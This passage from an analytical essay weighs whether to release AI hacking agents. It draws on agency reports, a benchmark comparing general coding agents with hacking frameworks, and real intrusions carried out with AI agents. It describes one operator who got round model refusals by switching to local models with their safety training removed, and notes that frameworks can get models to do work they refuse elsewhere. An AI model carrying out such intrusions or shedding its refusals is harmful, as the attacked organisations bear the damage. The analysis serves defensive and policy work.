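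They argue that the combination is new and that it matters because a limit in one place can make up for a missing one elsewhere. Metasploit's wide use was more tolerable because everyone knew what it could do. With an agent, all three limits weaken at once, so none can compensate for the others.

This argument is more convincing about accidents than about deliberate attacks. The Cairn user who attacked online shops chose the targets from a filtered list, and so was still directing the attack much as a Metasploit user would. Honest testers have more reason to worry about an agent that strays out of scope. For an author deciding whether to publish, the number of new users and the chance of later model upgrades probably matter most, because they affect how much misuse will follow and are hard to estimate.

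### What government agencies reported

In its guidance of 1 December 2026, CISA says that agent frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each one, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. CISA therefore recommends familiar defences, such as taking systems off the public internet, patching promptly and dividing networks into segments. The advice is all for defenders and does not cover whether developers should release such tools. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

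Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed its first cases of cyberattacks involving AI agents on 24 November. NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* describes a "clear shift" in the threat, but the shift is that common methods have become much faster. The agents exploited known flaws and weak passwords, and could switch to another known method when a defence blocked them. The centre wants organisations to install critical patches on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of the centre as saying that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw.

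The Swiss centre first said that every such attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later the count was about four successes in five attacks, according to The News International's *Switzerland reports five cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026). Organisations are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often the agents succeed.

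Italy's cybersecurity agency put more emphasis on who can attack. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, it said that agents let even attackers "with little structure" get results that used to require skilled people and resources. It had also seen agents combine several minor flaws into one attack and write malicious code during the intrusion. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of six agents, one of which coordinated the others and assigned them work. Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, warned of a possible "avalanche" of attacks if autonomous hacking becomes available at bargain prices.

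### Where the two views conflict

Happe and colleagues agree with CISA about the methods. In the abuse reports they reviewed, attackers mostly used language models to speed up their work. Both recommend ordinary precautions, such as exposing fewer systems to attack.

The apparent conflict arises partly because CISA describes what a defender finds on a network, while Happe and colleagues ask what an author can foresee before release. An agent can combine familiar steps in an order that its author didn't expect. The code that Italy saw agents write during attacks may have been new, but it served familiar purposes, such as avoiding security software.

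The sources differ more clearly about users. Happe and colleagues think the skill needed has "dropped sharply", and the Italian agency's findings support them. CISA's statement about speed and scale would be true even if every user were already an expert. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint gave Otto some evidence that skill still matters. Criminals on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run the frameworks. Gray is watching for services that would run the attacks for paying customers, which would remove much of that difficulty. A free download may therefore help experienced attackers first and beginners later.

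Even if only speed and scale have changed, better defence may not be enough, and the increase in scale is itself a reason for an author to hesitate before releasing a tool. A tool that lets one person attack ten times as many organisations may do more harm than a new technique that few people can use, and many of the additional victims will be slow to patch.

Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, because producing an attack or a false report takes far less work than dealing with one. They use curl as a case study. The share of its security reports that were valid fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025 as the number of AI-generated reports surged, and in early 2026 curl stopped paying for reports. Quality then improved so much that curl's lead maintainer was spending hours a day on good reports. This work is still a burden, but it makes curl safer, so the case is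 now weaker evidence of an advantage for attackers.

### General coding agents on the same tasks

A general coding agent can already write a program, run it, read the result and try again, which is much of what hacking a website involves. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, tested how much a purpose-built hacking framework adds to this. They ran three general coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, on the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. To solve each task, an agent must break into the application and retrieve a hidden string. They planted a new random string each time, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering an old one.

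All three agents first attempted the full set twice using GPT-5, with a limit of $0.75 per task. The researchers then ran Codex with two newer models and compared its results with the published scores of two hacking frameworks, MAPTA and PentestGPT V2.

| Agent | Model | Average solved per attempt | Solved at least once in two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | GPT-5 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | 53.4% | 64.4% |
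| Codex | GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| MAPTA (hacking framework) | GPT-5 | 76.9% | No figure |
| Codex | GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% |
| PentestGPT V2 (hacking framework) | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | No figure |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% |

With the same model, the hacking frameworks scored 9.6 and 5.2 percentage points higher than Codex. Changing the model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raised Codex's score by 25 points. The GPT-5.5 runs had larger budgets, but the model solved 89 of the 104 tasks for no more than $0.75 each. On this benchmark, a better model therefore helped much more than a specialised framework.

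Codex with GPT-5 could also make up the difference by trying again, solving 81 tasks across two attempts, one more than MAPTA solved in a single attempt. But the two attempts cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA, so the framework saved money. An attacker may not mind spending another $34, though a second attempt gives the victim another chance to notice the attack.

Codex solved fewer tasks when given written security instructions, averaging 61 with one set and 64 with another, compared with 70 without them. Some frameworks consist largely of such instructions, and these results suggest that the instructions alone may add little. Each version had only two attempts, though, so some of the difference could be chance. Without the instructions, Codex solved 22 tasks in only one of its two attempts.

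Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun the two hacking frameworks themselves, so differences in setup could explain part of the gap. The tasks are also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. A more serious limitation is that each task is a single website with nobody defending it.

A small advantage on single tasks could become a large one in a real intrusion. Suppose an attack needs five steps in a row, each as hard as an average benchmark task, and one failure ends it. An agent that succeeds at 67.3% of steps would complete the attack 14% of the time, while one that succeeds at 76.9% would complete it 27% of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which narrows the gap.

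The university test of ARTEMIS gives some idea of the gap on a live network, where Codex earned about 73% as many points as ARTEMIS when both used the same model. MAPTA, which beat Codex on the benchmark, scored nothing in the university test because its model refused the task. General agents can therefore partly replace a good framework, and benchmark rankings don't reliably predict which agent will do better on a real network.

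### Attackers who did without a ready-made framework

Real attackers have used general agents too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner breached 14 companies while the agents did most of the work. The beginner also made serious mistakes, so the agents had not made them an expert. One case can't show how many other beginners tried and failed, but it shows that a person with little skill could do real damage without ARTEX or anything like it.

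A more ambitious operator attacked government systems in Taiwan, which confirmed the attack in August 2026. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* says the operator combined two general open-source agent projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and added software that coordinated up to eight agents at once. The operation reached the national nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. The operator must have had some skill to connect the parts and write the coordinating software.

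BOSSAI, a system of 12 agents that attacked Taiwanese emergency services and other targets, is poor evidence that attackers could manage without published hacking frameworks. The security company Acronis reported on 4 November that a single operator built the system, but also that it used open-source penetration-testing agents.

The system wasn't very efficient either. The agents could not communicate with one another, so the operator copied output between them by hand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The operator targeted hundreds of organisations in at least 11 countries and broke into or took data from about 10. One scanning tool reported a critical flaw that didn't exist. The agents also skipped a military base in Honduras because they classed it as out of scope.

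The operator's main difficulty was finding a model that would do the work. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit flaws, and some Chinese open-weight models refused too. The operator switched to local models with their safety training removed, which Acronis found less effective and prone to mistakes. In this case, the models' refusals hindered the attacker more than any shortage of frameworks did. But the beginner who breached 14 companies got plenty of help from commercial agents, so nobody can count on refusals to stop other attackers.

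### What near-equal general agents would mean for release

If a general agent does nearly as well as a new framework, withholding the framework would prevent few intrusions, because attackers could carry out most of the same attacks with the general agent. Publishing the framework would also help testers less, since they can use the general agent too. An author who argues that attackers have good alternatives therefore can't also claim that defenders badly need the release, unless the framework offers defenders something that attackers don't want, such as a proper report for a client.

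A framework can still make an attack more convenient. Thousands of people installed ARTEX when general coding agents were already available, so many presumably wanted something easier to set up or better at handling several targets. Litvak found that attackers avoided tools that were hard to use, which suggests that this convenience could matter a good deal. A framework may also get a model to do work that it refuses in a general agent, as happened with ARTEMIS. That difference would not show up on a benchmark where the general agent refuses nothing.

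Regulating the release of hacking frameworks would also be less useful if general agents performed nearly as well. A rule limited to tools made for hacking would cover CyberStrikeAI but not Hermes Agent, and few people would support withdrawing general coding agents that programmers use every day. The companies that host models would have most of the remaining control, and nobody would have much control over people who run open-weight models.

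Authors could measure what their framework adds before deciding whether to release it. They could run it and a good general agent with the same model on the same realistic network, then compare how far each gets, how often the model refuses and how much supervision each needs. If the framework is far better, they can't justify release by saying attackers already have something similar. They would need to repeat the comparison when models improve, because a stronger model may make the framework unnecessary or much more effective.

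### Published tools as training data

In the 2019 dispute, people assumed that somebody had to read a published technique or download a tool before misusing it. Patrick Fussell, in an article for IBM, adds that companies may now train models on the same material. Less experienced attackers once had to read carefully, build a test system and fix their mistakes before they could use a new technique, which gave defenders some time to prepare. Fussell thinks models are removing that delay.

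Publishing a project's code is harder to reverse once a model has learned from it. Even if every copy disappeared, the model would keep what it learned, and someone could then benefit from the project without knowing it had existed.

Fussell gives no measurements, and the effect of one release would be hard to isolate. One blog post is a tiny part of what a large model learns from, so it probably makes little difference unless many people discuss or copy the technique. All published research together could still have a large effect.

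The Codex results are consistent with models already knowing a lot about hacking. If GPT-5 had lacked basic knowledge of web attacks, the added security instructions should have helped. But the instructions may simply have been poor, and the results don't show where the model's knowledge came from. A better test would give models no internet access and compare how well they use techniques of similar difficulty published shortly before and shortly after their training data ends.

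Keeping a technique out of training data wouldn't be enough if the technique were still public. An agent with internet access can find a new article or download exploit code during an attack. Authors who want to prevent this would have to keep the material private, as Fussell expects the most advanced researchers to do. Fussell sees benefits in this privacy, because techniques would work for longer and defenders in trusted groups would get earlier and better information. Defenders outside those groups would get less information, and they include most of the small organisations that agents can now attack cheaply.

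Secrecy about new research would also do little to prevent the attacks that CISA and the Swiss centre describe, which exploit known flaws and weak passwords. Models have had years of public material on both to learn from. The training-data argument therefore supports withholding a new technique more strongly than it supports withdrawing an agent that uses old ones.

### Recommendations for releasing agents

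Happe and colleagues say the lack of reliable safeguards "motivates discussions" about proportionate limits on access, at least until defenders are better prepared or technical controls improve. They don't call for a general ban on publishing hacking agents, and their main recommendations on release are more specific.

| For whom | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Tool authors | Record what the agent does, name the exact models tested, and test at least two |
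| Tool authors | Publish a safety review that covers what the framework should refuse, what it can't reliably refuse, and how others might modify it |
| Researchers and publishers | Put defence first, keep attack components behind controlled access, and assess each work's possible misuse before publication |
| Model makers | Keep models with offensive abilities closed, check who the customers are, and add safeguards to every model |
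| Regulators | Seek international rules that define controlled tools narrowly and exempt research, and involve security researchers in writing them |
| Regulators | Require human oversight of agents in regulated industries |

Testing two models is meant to separate the framework's contribution from the model's, but it shows only how much the model matters, not what the framework adds to a general agent. Dhakal and colleagues recommend that researchers also test an ordinary coding agent with the same model. This would fill the gap at little cost, since their three agents cost between $12 and $28 per attempt at the full benchmark with GPT-5.

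The advice to model makers is harder to apply. Happe and colleagues favour open-weight models because defenders can inspect and run them freely, but make an exception for models with offensive abilities. If an ordinary coding agent can solve 92% of a hacking benchmark, that exception may cover nearly every model useful for programming. Regulators or developers would have to set a limit on offensive ability, and that limit would keep changing as closed models improved.

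Keeping a tool's source code closed may also protect less than it used to. Happe and colleagues note that language models can help turn a compiled program back into readable code, which would make it easier for someone with a leaked copy to study the tool and remove its safeguards.

They also consider how far authors are to blame for later misuse. They imagine a careful author whose safeguards work until a user installs a more capable model that gets around them. If nobody could have anticipated this, they argue, it would be unfair to blame the author. That is reasonable for an early prototype. But their own agent, Cochise, improved many times over with newer models, so an author publishing today should expect a similar improvement, even without knowing which safeguard will fail. The recommended safety review would be a good place to say what happens to the project when a safeguard fails.

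Happe and colleagues acknowledge that regulators have less influence over criminals. Strict rules in one country may also move development to another. Most of the recommendations apply before an agent is public. They would have given the developers of ARTEX and Cairn more to consider beforehand, but little help deciding what to do once attackers were using the code.
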